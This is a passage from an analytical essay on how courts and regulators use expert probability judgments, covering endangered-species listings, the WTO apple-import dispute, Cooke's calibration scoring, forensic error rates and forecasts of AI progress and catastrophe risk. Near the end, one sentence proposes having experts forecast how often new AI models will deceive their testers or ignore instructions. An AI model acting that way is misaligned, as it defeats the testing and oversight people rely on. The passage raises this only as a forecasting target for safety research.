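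Winmill's separate reason for overturning the decision was the conduct of Julie MacDonald, a political appointee at the Interior Department with no background in biology. In an early draft of the briefing for the panel and the managers, staff admitted that the agency couldn't tell whether federal land rules were protecting the bird. MacDonald offered to "help" with that analysis, and the revised version omitted the admission. Good scoring rules can't repair an elicitation if someone has altered the information given to the experts. Winmill also thought that an official like MacDonald could distort science especially easily when it wasn't written down.

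The Service's best argument was that no court could make it hand a listing decision to scientists. Whether a 36% chance of extinction calls for legal protection is partly a question of policy, and there are good reasons to separate that question from estimating the chance. Winmill replied that the Service had not let the experts make even a recommendation and had then failed to document what they said. A full record would probably have met most of his concern, although he also had "serious reservations" about the Service using the process again.

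### Ten points each

The National Marine Fisheries Service, which handles most ocean species, has its scientists score the legal question more directly. Each member of a biological review team gets ten "likelihood points" and can express uncertainty by splitting them among categories that match the Act's definitions: in danger of extinction, likely to become endangered, or neither.

The obvious summary is the total, or the average per member. In this invented example with two teams of six, each cell lists a member's points for "in danger," "likely to become endangered" and "neither," in that order.

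| Member | Team 1 | Team 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1, 5, 4 | 3, 7, 0 |
| B | 1, 5, 4 | 3, 7, 0 |
| C | 1, 5, 4 | 0, 10, 0 |
| D | 1, 5, 4 | 0, 2, 8 |
| E | 1, 5, 4 | 0, 2, 8 |
| F | 1, 5, 4 | 0, 2, 8 |
| **Total** | **6, 30, 24** | **6, 30, 24** |

Both teams give 36 of their 60 points, or 60%, to the two protected categories, and the average member of each scores 1, 5, 4. All six members of Team 1 gave those scores, leaning slightly toward protection. Nobody on Team 2 did, because three members are sure the species needs protection and three are fairly sure it doesn't. If the agency had picked another skeptic like D instead of C, Team 2's points for "neither" would rise from 24 to 32, a majority, and the conclusion would reverse.

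The points can also hide the size of the risk. Boveng, Bengtson and colleagues (2008), in *Status Review of the Ribbon Seal (Histriophoca fasciata)*, report a team of eight's review of the seal, which breeds on sea ice in the Bering Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk. They give the number of the team's 80 points that supported each of three conclusions, and they required 41 points to call an outcome "likely."

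| Conclusion | Points out of 80 |
| --- | --- |
| The seal is not in danger of extinction now | 78 |
| Its population is likely to decline gradually | 51 |
| It is not likely to become endangered by 2050 | 57 |

The 57 points measure the team's confidence that the seal was "not likely" to become endangered, and they don't mean that it has a 71% chance of staying out of danger. If all eight members were certain that the chance of the seal becoming endangered by 2050 was 40%, each could put all ten points on "not likely," because 40% is less than half, and the score would be 80 out of 80. The sage-grouse panel's scores were more informative in this respect, since they at least showed the chance of extinction by a given year.

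### What the courts let agencies do

The fisheries service followed its team and declined to list the seal. The Center for Biological Diversity and Greenpeace sued and lost in *Center for Biological Diversity v. Lubchenco* (N.D. Cal. 2010). They argued that the foreseeable future should not end at 2050, because the ice would keep shrinking after that. The agency answered that climate projections up to 2050 largely agree, while later ones depend heavily on future emissions. Judge Elizabeth Laporte thought the agency could also have reasonably concluded that warming would continue to 2100. She upheld its choice anyway, because courts defer to an agency's expertise when its predictions are uncertain and it has explained them.

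Laporte's opinion never mentions the points. The case shows that a decision built on the method can survive judicial review, but she didn't examine whether 57 out of 80 points was enough or what the doubters had thought. The sage-grouse file had every expert's scores but none of their reasons, whereas the seal team explained its reasoning in a review of more than 100 pages and gave only the total scores. Judges evidently care much more about the reasons, because they need them to check that a decision follows from the evidence.

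Laporte relied on an appeals court ruling that goes further, the Ninth Circuit's *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn* (2009). A slight majority of the review team had considered steelhead trout in the upper Columbia River in danger of extinction, but the team had scored only the fish that spawn naturally. The fisheries service also considered fish from hatcheries, and partly for that reason it listed the steelhead in the less serious category, as threatened. The court upheld the listing, writing that assessing a species' chance of extinction "involves a great deal of predictive judgment."

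An earlier case with the same name, *Trout Unlimited v. Lohn* (D. Or. 2007), had the opposite outcome. It concerned coho salmon on the Oregon coast. The review team had given 73 points to "likely to become endangered" and 57 to "not likely," and had explained the split in its report. The majority thought that recent large runs were due mostly to favorable ocean conditions and less fishing, and that the fish might not survive another long period of poor ocean conditions. The minority thought the runs showed that the salmon could recover.

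The fisheries service first adopted the majority's view and proposed listing the coho. It then withdrew the proposal, partly because of a new assessment by the State of Oregon, which opposed the listing. The court ruled for Trout Unlimited, the conservation group that had sued. The majority was only 56%, and the agency could have sided with the minority and quoted its reasons. But the good record also made it easy to see that the agency had changed its mind, and to ask whether the state's evidence was better than that of the agency's own scientists.

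The same Oregon court rejected a rule that the species should always get the benefit of the doubt. If any possibility of future danger were enough, it said, nearly every species would have to be listed. An agency may therefore decide against protection when its expert panel is divided, but a decision that dismisses a high estimate is much harder to defend. In *Western Watersheds Project v. Foss* (2005), another case from Idaho, the Fish and Wildlife Service had an estimate of a 64% chance that a plant called slickspot peppergrass would go extinct within 100 years. It declined to list the plant on the grounds that a conservation agreement would postpone the danger beyond the foreseeable future, but it hadn't said how long that was. The court found this arbitrary.

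The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service reconsidered the sage-grouse and announced in 2010 that it qualified for listing but would have to wait behind higher priorities. Western Watersheds Project sued again, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Idaho (2012) ruled for the agency. In 2015 the Service decided that the sage-grouse did not need listing.

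## Import risk numbers for apples at the World Trade Organization

In 2010 the World Trade Organization (WTO) reviewed an Australian risk analysis that assigned a probability to almost every stage of an apple's journey from a New Zealand orchard to an Australian tree. The judges in the sage-grouse cases had mostly wanted reasons for an agency's final decision, but the WTO also wanted reasons for the individual probabilities.

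Australia banned New Zealand apples in 1921, two years after fire blight turned up in Auckland. Fire blight is a bacterial disease that can kill apple trees, and Australia doesn't have it. New Zealand asked for access without success in 1986, 1989 and 1995, and asked again in January 1999. Biosecurity Australia, a government agency, published its final risk analysis in November 2006. The director of quarantine then agreed to let the apples in if they came from orchards with no symptoms of fire blight and had been disinfected. Other conditions dealt with a fungus and the apple leafcurling midge, a small fly whose larvae feed on apple leaves.

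New Zealand complained to the WTO. A panel, which works roughly like a trial court, ruled in its favor in August 2010, and Australia appealed. The Appellate Body's ruling on that appeal, *Australia* (2010), describes how the analysis worked.

### From orchard to outbreak

The team assumed that New Zealand would send between 50 million and 400 million apples a year, most likely 150 million, and that nobody took any precautions. For fire blight, it then estimated:

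1. The share of apples that would arrive carrying the bacteria. The team split the trip into eight steps, some of which could contaminate clean fruit and others of which could kill the bacteria. It gave each step a probability and added up ten possible routes through them. The answer was 3.9%, or nearly 6 million apples a year.
2. The share of packing houses, wholesalers, shops, restaurants and households close enough to a plant that could catch the disease.
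3. The chance that bacteria from one discarded apple would reach such a plant, which the team called "exposure."
4. The chance that the disease would take hold there and spread.

Most of these estimates were ranges. A computer program combined them into a yearly probability of an outbreak, which the team translated into a word. The team then used a grid to get the overall risk from that word and a second word for how bad an outbreak would be. The team rated the consequences of fire blight "high," and Australia accepts only "negligible" or "very low" risk.

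| Word for the likelihood | Yearly probability | Risk if consequences are "high" | Restrictions? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 70 to 100% | High | Yes |
| Moderate | 30 to 70% | High | Yes |
| Low | 5 to 30% | Moderate | Yes |
| Very low | 0.1 to 5% | Low | Yes |
| Extremely low | 1 in a million to 0.1% | Very low | No |
| Negligible | 0 to 1 in a million | Negligible | No |

Fire blight came out as "very low," one row too high for unrestricted imports.

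### How a negligible chance became 75 events a year

The team also used the bottom row of this table for single apples. It put the chance of exposure at between zero and one in a million per infested apple, a range its own table described as an event that "would almost certainly not occur." It gave the range a uniform distribution, which treats every value inside it as equally likely. The mean is the midpoint:

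(0 + 1 in a million) ÷ 2 = 0.5 in a million

That is a tiny number for one apple, but not for a year's imports:

150,000,000 × 0.0000005 = 75 events a year

Something that almost certainly won't happen would then happen about every five days.

The team applied the exposure range only to infested apples, so its model was less extreme than this. With six million infested apples a year and a 0.5 in a million chance of transfer from each, there would be about three transfers a year if every apple ended up near a susceptible plant. Most apples don't, and the bacteria still have to take hold after a transfer. New Zealand calculated that the model implied an outbreak about once every 22 years. If the top of the range had been 1 in 100 million, with everything else unchanged, the interval would have been about 2,220 years.

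An annual outbreak probability of 4.5%, or one outbreak in 22 years, is rated "very low." A probability of 0.045%, or one outbreak in 2,220 years, is rated "extremely low," and under Australia's own grid the apples would then have needed no fire blight restrictions. The rating changes when the top of the range is about 1 in 45 million.

The panel found that the team had not properly justified the range and that the uniform distribution tended to inflate the risk further. According to Raja (2010), in *Australian ban on New Zealand apples ruled WTO-illegal*, the panel said these flaws together turned "the remotest of possibilities" into events that happen "with some frequency." The panel did not accept New Zealand's complaint that the team had also exaggerated the number of apples.

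The team said it used uniform distributions when it knew too little to pick a most likely value. But a uniform distribution from zero to one in a million implies a 90% chance that the true figure is above 1 in 10 million, and a 99% chance that it is above 1 in 100 million. The team had no evidence for these percentages, and had itself acknowledged that in some circumstances the true figure would be zero.

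Ricardo Sgrillo, one of the panel's advisers on risk assessment, thought the team should have used a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value. This would have helped less than one might expect, as the table shows by applying several distributions to the same 150 million apples.

| Distribution for the chance per apple | Mean, per million | Events a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 in a million | 0.5 | 75 |
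| Triangular, 0 to 1 in a million, with its peak at 0 | 0.33 | 50 |
| Equal weight on each factor of ten, from 1 in 10 billion to 1 in a million | 0.11 | 16 |
| Uniform, 0 to 1 in 100 million | 0.005 | 0.75 |

Moving the peak to zero removes only a third of the events, while lowering the top of the range a hundredfold removes 99% of them. The mean depends mostly on the top of the range, much as it could depend mostly on one expert's high estimate in an earthquake study.

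The same range implies little risk for a product imported in small numbers. For 10,000 live animals a year, a probability of 0.5 in a million per animal means an average of one event every 200 years. New Zealand complained that the ranges had come from a different context and that nobody had explained why they suited apples. The WTO Appellate Body noted that such a range gives very different results depending on how many units a country imports.

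### Australia's defense of the range

Australia replied that the team had chosen the numbers first and used the word "negligible" only as a label. It also said that the range appeared at just two points in the fire blight analysis. The other was the chance that a clean apple picks up bacteria during final packing and shipping, for which the team had used a triangular distribution. By Australia's count, that step contaminated only 72 apples a year, compared with 6 million that were already infested.

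Australia was right about the shipping step, where even a hundredfold error would hardly change the total because the 72 apples are added to millions of others. But the model multiplies the number of infested apples by the exposure figure, so if that figure is a hundred times too high, the estimated chance of an outbreak is also a hundred times too high.

The Appellate Body also found that the label mattered, because the method turned numbers into words and then used the words to decide whether to restrict trade. The match between the numbers and the words therefore had to be objective.

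Tom Deckers, one of the panel's fire blight specialists, gave Australia some support by testifying that zero to one in a million was "very low" and therefore "true." This mistake is easy to make because one in a million sounds very low to someone who isn't thinking about millions of apples, and O'Hagan warned that people judge small probabilities badly. New Zealand pointed out that Deckers had admitted limited expertise in risk methods. The Appellate Body took him to mean only that the chance was small, which nobody disputed.

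### The legal test

The WTO's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures covers rules that protect people, animals and plants from pests and disease. A country may choose how much risk to accept, but it must base its restrictions on a risk assessment. For a pest, the country must evaluate how likely the pest is to enter, establish itself or spread, and what damage it could do, taking into account the available scientific evidence. A country with too little evidence for an assessment may adopt provisional measures.

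WTO panels may neither redo a country's risk assessment nor simply defer to it. They ask whether the science comes from a respected and qualified source, even if it represents a minority view. They also ask whether the reasoning is "objective and coherent," meaning that the evidence sufficiently supports the conclusions, and whether the results justify the import restrictions.

The panel in this case appointed seven outside specialists and went through the fire blight analysis step by step. It faulted four of the eight importation steps. At the first step, for example, the team assumed the bacteria would be present in 100% of the orchards supplying the apples. The panel accepted that the team's sources were respectable but found they didn't support that figure.

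The panel objected more broadly to how the team had used expert judgment. The team discussed the evidence at length and then gave a range, with little explanation of how it got from one to the other. Suppose, hypothetically, that four studies find bacteria on 0%, 1%, 3% and 40% of fruit, and a team estimates "2 to 5%." The team may have dropped the 40% because that study sampled badly diseased trees, or it may have chosen a compromise. Readers can't check the range unless they know which.

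The panel said that expert judgment can be an important tool but "is not a substitute for scientific data." It wanted Australia to show that the judgments were documented, transparent and based on reliable scientific information, even where such information was scarce.

### Should the WTO defer to qualified scientists?

Australia argued on appeal that the panel had demanded too much. It said that risk assessors must produce an answer even when the evidence is thin or conflicting, and that qualified scientists had done so. In its view, the panel should have asked only whether each judgment fell within a range that the scientific community would consider legitimate. Australia also argued that the requirement of objective and coherent reasoning applied only to the final conclusion. It read international plant protection standards as requiring its assessors to say where they had used judgment,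 but not how they had arrived at each number.

The Appellate Body disagreed on every point. It held that the lenient "legitimate science" test applies to the evidence an assessor relies on, not to the conclusions drawn from it. Expert judgment is part of the assessor's reasoning, so it gets the same scrutiny as the rest of that reasoning. The panel had to examine the intermediate steps because the team had given no separate reasons for its overall result. The international standards call for documenting the whole process. Using expert judgment was "not in itself objectionable," but the team had to explain it.

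The Appellate Body was right on the main point. Nobody has measured the chance that one discarded apple infects a tree, so it would be very hard to show that either 1 in a million or 1 in 100 million is outside a legitimate range. Yet the choice between them determines whether Australia may restrict the trade. Under Australia's test, a government could pick whichever figure suited it.

The ruling gives less guidance on how much explanation is enough. Experts can explain their probability judgments only up to a point, like the seismologist who says 10% but can't explain why it isn't 5%. A sensible reading is that the assessor must at least justify the order of magnitude, especially where it affects the result.

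Australia also argued, reasonably, that the panel should have asked whether the flaws were serious enough to undermine the assessment as a whole. The Appellate Body answered that a panel doesn't have to weigh each flaw separately if together they are serious enough. But some errors in this analysis made no difference. The team had two estimates of how many apples would carry the midge, 4.1% from its own method and 0.13% from New Zealand's data. Although the first was about 30 times higher, both led to a "low" risk because the grid treats "high" and "moderate" likelihoods the same. For fire blight, New Zealand's comparison of 22 years with 2,220 shows that the flaw did matter. The panel couldn't do its own risk assessment, but it could have asked Australia to rerun the program with a different range.

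An American court would probably have looked less closely. It would have asked for reasons, as the Idaho judge did in the sage-grouse case, but it would normally have worked from the agency's record without appointing its own scientists. A court as deferential as the one in *Baltimore Gas* might have accepted Australia's range as a cautious choice.

### Who chose the numbers

New Zealand (2010) told the Appellate Body that the analysis was less technical than Australia made it sound. The team worked by consensus, and one member owned an Australian apple business and had chaired an industry group that opposed the imports. An Australian Senate committee had recommended including someone from the industry, and a Senate inquiry had recommended the quantitative approach. Australia said it used numbers because they made the analysis more transparent and objective.

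New Zealand, as a party to the dispute, had every reason to stress this, and the Appellate Body's reasoning on expert judgment doesn't rely on it. Still, including experts with a stake in the result is a serious weakness in an elicitation. An apple grower may know a great deal about packing houses but also stands to lose money if imports are cheap. When a team agrees on one range by consensus, nobody outside can see whether a member with a stake pushed it up. The rule for nuclear waste at WIPP, by contrast, requires DOE to submit every expert's opinion.

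Outside review did not prevent the analysis from failing either. Australia had set up the Eminent Scientists Group to increase confidence in such analyses. *Report of the Eminent Scientists Group on the Import Risk of Apples* (Radcliffe, Nairn and colleagues, 2006) went to the director of quarantine in October, a month before the analysis was published.

### What New Zealand won

The Appellate Body upheld the finding that Australia's analysis was not a proper risk assessment. It reversed a separate finding that the fire blight and midge restrictions were stricter than necessary, reasoning that flaws in Australia's analysis didn't prove that New Zealand's milder alternatives would be safe enough. New Zealand had shown that Australia's numbers were unsupported, but not what the correct numbers were.

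That was enough to open Australia's market. WTO members adopted the rulings on 17 December 2010, and New Zealand's foreign ministry (MFAT) records that Australia had until 17 August 2011 to comply. In September 2011, *Australians Get Their First Taste of New Zealand Apples in Ninety Years* (Lewis 2011) reported that the ban was over. Importers can now bring in New Zealand apples that meet Australia's published conditions, according to the Australian Department of Agriculture's *Apples from New Zealand March 2007*.

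## Scoring experts on questions with known answers

An expert can explain a probability well, as the WTO wanted Australia to do, and still be wrong. One way to judge how far to trust experts is to ask them questions with known answers and check their responses. Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, developed the best-known method for doing this, the classical model, in the late 1980s. It is the main attempt to give elicited probabilities the error rate that courts consider under *Daubert*.

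### How the classical model works

The test questions, called seed questions, come from the expert's own field. The analyst knows the answers or soon will, but the expert doesn't. In one study of food poisoning for the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, 48 experts had to estimate how many of 11,277 samples of raw ground beef had tested positive for salmonella in 2016. The correct answer was 200.

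For each question the expert gives three numbers: a low one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high one that it has a 95% chance of falling below. These numbers divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the truth will land in those bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time in the long run.

The calibration score is the chance that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. Calleo (2026), in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, sets out the formula:

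I = Σ sₖ × ln(sₖ / pₖ)

calibration score = P(χ²₃ ≥ 2N × I)

Here N is the number of seed questions, sₖ is the share of true answers that landed in bin k, and pₖ is the share expected there from a calibrated expert. I is the relative entropy, which is zero when the two sets of shares match and grows as they differ more. For a calibrated expert, 2N × I roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom, because the four shares must add up to 100%.

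Suppose that on ten questions the truth falls once below the expert's range, four times in each middle bin and once above the range. Then

2N × I = 20 × [0.2 × ln(0.1/0.05) + 0.8 × ln(0.4/0.45)] = 0.89

and the score is 0.83. The table compares this with some other results.

| True answers in each bin | 2N × I | Calibration score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
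| 0, 2, 8, 0 | 5.96 | 0.11 |
| 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| 4, 1, 1, 4 | 27.25 | 0.000005 |

With ten questions, no expert can match the 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% split exactly, so the highest available score is 0.83. The truth always fell within the range given by the expert in the third row, but that expert guessed too low on eight questions. The expert in the last row was badly overconfident, since the truth fell outside the expert's 90% range on eight questions.

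Any juror would understand an error rate like "eight out of ten," but the score is harder to explain in court. It isn't the probability that the expert is calibrated, and it depends on how many questions the analyst asked. An expert whose 90% ranges miss 40% of the time scores 0.10 on ten questions but 0.006 on twenty.

An expert could score well on calibration by giving uselessly wide ranges, so the model also has an information score. For each question the analyst takes the smallest interval that contains every expert's numbers and the true answer, and extends it by 10% at each end. The score is then

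information = average over questions of Σ pₖ × ln(pₖ / rₖ)

where rₖ is the share of the interval that bin k takes up. If the interval runs from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 20, 50 and 80 earns 0.23, and one who answers 40, 50 and 60 earns 1.15.

Each expert's weight is proportional to calibration × information, and experts whose calibration falls below a cutoff get no weight. The analyst picks the cutoff that gives the combined forecast the best score on the seed questions. Calibration affects the weights much more than information does because it varies much more. If the cautious expert's calibration is 0.83 and the confident expert's is 0.000005, the cautious expert gets about 31,000 times the weight despite having an information score only a fifth as high.

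### Does it beat a plain average?

The classical model is worth using only if it does better than giving every expert the same weight, which is much easier. In the first large comparison, performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. But *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) points out that this comparison measured performance with the classical model's own formula, and on the same seed questions used to set the weights.

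Clemen (2008), in *Comment on Cooke's classical method*, tested the model on questions that had not been used to set the weights. In each of 14 studies, Clemen removed one seed question at a time, rebuilt the weights from the others and predicted the missing answer. Performance weights did better in nine studies, which was weak evidence because a fair coin would come up heads at least nine times in 14 about one time in five. Other researchers later ran the same test on 40 studies and found no significant difference.

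Cooke replied that the test is biased, and Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, illustrate the bias with a coin. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, and ten tosses give five heads and five tails. The experts deserve equal weight, so their combined forecast is 50% heads. If one tail is removed, the first expert looks four times as credible on the remaining nine tosses, so the combined forecast becomes 68% heads and gives the removed tail only a 32% chance. Removing a head does the reverse. Every toss therefore looks badly predicted, even though the original combination was fine. The example proves that the bias exists, but not that it was big enough to explain Clemen's result.

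Colson and Cooke preferred to build the weights from 80% of the seed questions and score them on the other 20%, repeating this for every possible split. In 33 studies that various organizations had commissioned since 2006, performance weights scored better in 26, which would happen by chance about one time in a thousand. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the test to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights scored better in 42.

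Performance weights outperform equal weights because they produce narrower ranges. On the held-out questions, their average calibration score was somewhat lower than that of equal weights, 0.43 against 0.54, but their information score was much higher, and doubling that score roughly halves the width of a 90% range. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average a calibration score of 0.5, so neither figure is bad. Still, a regulator worried about a rare disaster may not want to give up any calibration for a narrower range, because the narrower range could exclude the disaster.

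Cooke and colleagues also report that performance weights give better single best guesses, with a "65% reduction" in error compared with averaging the experts' medians. The typical error from averaging medians was 1.65 times as large, so the reduction is 39%, which is still a good result. In the ground beef question, averaging the 48 medians gave 533, while both ways of combining the experts' full ranges gave figures close to the true value of 200.

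Cooke and colleagues tested whether the differences between experts' scores could be due to luck. They shuffled the answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times, which produces imaginary experts who differ only by luck. If the real differences were also luck, the real panel's average calibration score should beat 95% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. I find this the most persuasive of the tests because it doesn't depend on any particular weighting formula. The result is still compatible with some panels having members who are about equally good, and Cooke and colleagues estimate that around a fifth of panels do.

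All of these tests compare some seed questions with other seed questions. As O'Hagan notes in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation*, none of them checks the forecasts the experts were hired to make, because the true answers rarely become known. Cooke also co-wrote both of the large reviews, so it would help a lot if an independent team repeated them.

### What can go wrong with the seed questions

About three quarters of the 530 experts scored below 0.05, which a calibrated expert should do only one time in 20. Some of them may just have been unlucky, however. The formula treats the seed questions as independent, but analysts often choose questions that share a cause, such as the same economic indicator in several countries. One surprise can then push many answers into the wrong bins at once.

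Calleo found in simulations that a test at the 5% level can reject as many as 68% of perfectly calibrated experts when the seed questions are correlated. In three real studies in the social sciences, 18 to 21 seed questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. Adding more questions of the same kind eventually stops helping. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even a thousand of them carry no more information than about 15 independent ones.

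Clemen also asked whether the scoring rewards experts for saying what they believe, and on a short test it may not. Suppose an expert on a ten-question test is sure that the first nine true values fell inside the ranges, five below the median and four above. An honest tenth answer would most likely produce counts of either 0, 5, 5, 0, which scores 0.55, or 0, 6, 4, 0, which scores 0.47. Deliberately setting the tenth range much too low would produce 0, 5, 4, 1, which scores 0.68. Colson and Cooke reply that honesty is the best strategy in the long run, which is true, but that does little to solve the problem on a ten-question test.

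The weights can also be unstable, which an opposing lawyer could exploit. A 2018 study of the ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights using every possible set of 13 questions, only eight experts ever received any weight, and for seven of those eight the weight ranged from zero to 100% depending on which three questions were left out.

Finally, scoring requires good questions, and the firm that ran EPA's elicitation on fine particles decided it couldn't find them. It may have given up too early, since Cooke and colleagues' list of the model's applications includes a study of fine particles done with Harvard University and the government of Kuwait in 2004 and 2005.

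### Why earthquake panels don't use the scores

Projects that follow the SSHAC process for earthquake hazard don't weight their experts by seed scores, mostly because they aim to represent the full range of defensible views. The classical model selects the combination of experts that performs best, and in 12 of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke reviewed, that was the best expert alone. A hazard estimate based on one seismologist, with everyone else given zero weight, would not show a nuclear regulator the range of views.

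The available seed questions are also a poor match. A plant's owner needs to know about shaking that comes once in 10,000 years, but seismologists have records of ordinary shaking from the past few decades. An expert could be excellent at predicting ordinary shaking and have no special insight into the rare kind.

The final judgments of SSHAC evaluators also depend partly on the workshops, so a test of each person's private knowledge measures only some of what shapes them.

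These are good reasons not to use scores to set the experts' weights, but weaker reasons not to collect scores. If an outlier had missed eight questions out of ten, a facilitator would have a scientific reason to reduce that expert's weight. Cooke and colleagues say that the classical model has informed decisions about the earthquake resistance of critical utility facilities, so it can be applied to earthquake questions.

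### Fingerprints, bullets and likelihood ratios

Forensic science has gone much further with known-answer tests because its experts make the same kind of judgment over and over. A firearms examiner, for example, looks at marks on two bullets and decides whether the same gun fired both, usually relying on training and experience rather than a formula.

In 2016 the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, a group of scientists who advised the White House, reviewed such methods in *Forensic Science in Criminal Courts*. It concluded that researchers can establish that a subjective method is valid only by giving many examiners many samples whose true source the researchers know, and counting the mistakes. Long experience and professional certification are not substitutes for this testing.

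For fingerprints, the Council found two suitable studies. Allowing for statistical uncertainty, the rate of false matches could be as high as 1 in 306 in a study by the FBI and 1 in 18 in one by a Florida police laboratory. For firearms, it found only one suitable study. In that study, 218 examiners made 2,178 comparisons of items from different guns. They wrongly declared 22 matches and answered "inconclusive" 735 times. The error rate depends on how we treat the inconclusive answers. It is 1 in 66 if we leave them out, as the Council did, 1 in 99 if we count them as correct, and about 1 in 3 if we count them as mistakes.

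The Department of Justice rejected the Council's approach in a 2021 statement, arguing that there are other ways to validate a method and that one study's error rate doesn't apply to every laboratory. The rule-makers who amended Rule 702 in 2023 were more sympathetic, and their official note says that a judge considering forensic testimony should, where possible, receive an estimate of the method's error rate.

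Some forensic experts avoid declaring a match and report a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the two samples have the same source than if they don't. Bayes' rule then says

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

Steven Lund and Hari Iyer, statisticians at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), questioned this practice in *Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017). They pointed out that the likelihood ratio in the formula is the decision maker's own, and that nothing in the theory calls for a juror to use the expert's instead. The ratio depends on modeling choices that reasonable experts make differently. If a juror starts with odds of 1 to 1,000, a ratio of 10,000 brings the probability to 91%, while a ratio of 100 brings it to 9%. Lund and Iyer wanted experts to show how much the ratio changes under other reasonable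 assumptions.

The same objection applies to any elicited probability that a witness gives a jury. The usual answer is that jurors routinely defer to experts, and can reasonably do so when the expert has a good record. A fingerprint examiner can have such a record, but someone estimating the chance of an event that has never happened can have a record only on other questions.

### Forecasters' records on AI

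Researchers have begun to collect such records for AI. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit, ran a tournament on threats to humanity. Its 169 participants included specialists and "superforecasters," whom an earlier project had picked from thousands of volunteers for their accuracy on world events. By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had answers, and the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the scores.

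The superforecasters and the specialists were about equally accurate overall, and individuals in both groups did worse than a simple rule that extended the current trend. Both groups underestimated AI progress. Across four measures of it, the superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and the specialists 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which the superforecasters had thought only 2.3% likely.

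The Institute also checked whether people's accuracy correlated with their views on the long-term risks, and every correlation was close to zero. So a classical-model analyst who weighted these people by their scores would have reached much the same risk estimate as one who weighted them equally.

This test is limited. *A Prediction Tournament Paradox* (2019) shows with simulations that even 100 questions are too few to reliably reveal who is most accurate, and the Institute had 38. Calleo's point about shared causes also applies, because AI models got better at nearly everything at once. Four misses on AI benchmarks are therefore closer to one big miss than to four independent ones.

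In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI and careers, scored forecasts covering a further 18 months and found the same pattern. He ranked superforecasters and the general public as the most out of date, followed by AI experts. The heads of AI companies came closest and were slightly too optimistic. In a survey from December 2024, more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution, found by AI agents, to one of those problems. Todd had put the chance of such a result by the end of 2027 at 7%.

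Todd chose which forecasts to include, including his own, after the results were known. But the errors on AI capabilities are so large and so consistently in one direction that different choices probably wouldn't change the ranking much. Forecasts about the wider world were more accurate. Most forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

Some people expected faster progress than occurred. *AI 2027*, published in 2025, is a detailed scenario of very rapid AI progress. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) graded their own predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and found that progress on the numerical ones was running at about 65% of the pace they had described, an estimate they later revised to about 75%.

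The top human and AI forecasters share a blind spot about AI progress. According to *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026), AI systems now match or beat top human forecasters on ordinary questions, yet in the summer of 2026 the best forecasters of both kinds gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium problem that year. A good record on elections and wars evidently doesn't carry over to AI progress, and nobody knows how well a good record on AI progress would carry over to AI catastrophe.

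There is a reason to expect that it would carry over only partly. A catastrophe estimate combines at least two judgments:

chance of catastrophe = chance that very powerful AI arrives × chance of catastrophe if it does

Suppose one forecaster puts these two probabilities at 40% and 5%, for a combined probability of 2%. Another agrees on the 40% but puts the second at 50%, for a combined 20%. If the record shows that both have underestimated the pace of AI progress, they might raise the 40% to 90%. Their combined probabilities would then more than double, to 4.5% and 45%, but would still differ by a factor of ten. Benchmark forecasts can show who was wrong about the first probability, but they provide almost no evidence about whether 5% or 50% is closer to the truth for the second.

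*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) proposes regular tournaments on AI milestones six to 24 months away, with separate records for AI researchers, superforecasters and prediction markets. These would mostly test judgments about how fast AI will advance. To test judgments about whether people can control the AI they build, an organizer could ask experts to predict, before anyone runs the tests, how often a new model will deceive its testers or ignore instructions. Those questions are still far removed from the question of extinction, but forecasters who put the risk of extinction at 5% mostly disagree with those who put it at 50% about whether people can keep control.

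## What surveys of AI catastrophe risk asked and found

Stuart Russell told OpenAI's lawyers under oath that he couldn't tell where the widely quoted estimates of extinction risk came from. Some come from interviews, and it may not be possible to trace those any further. Others come from surveys, where anyone can check the question, who received it and how many replied. Published survey estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe range from under 0.1% to over 20%, partly because the surveys asked different people about different events.

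### Machine-learning researchers and the 5 percent figure

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, California, has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports the 2022 and 2023 rounds. In 2022 the group wrote to researchers who had published at either of two leading conferences, and 738 (17%) took part. In 2023 it wrote to about 20,000 researchers who had published at one of five conferences or in one journal, paid participants, and received 2,778 responses (15%).

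The survey asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species." Each respondent got one of three versions of the question at random. An earlier version of the paper, by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), gives the exact wording and the 2023 results.

| What the question asked about | Answers | Median | Mean | Share answering 10% or more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
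| "Future AI advances" causing the harm | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
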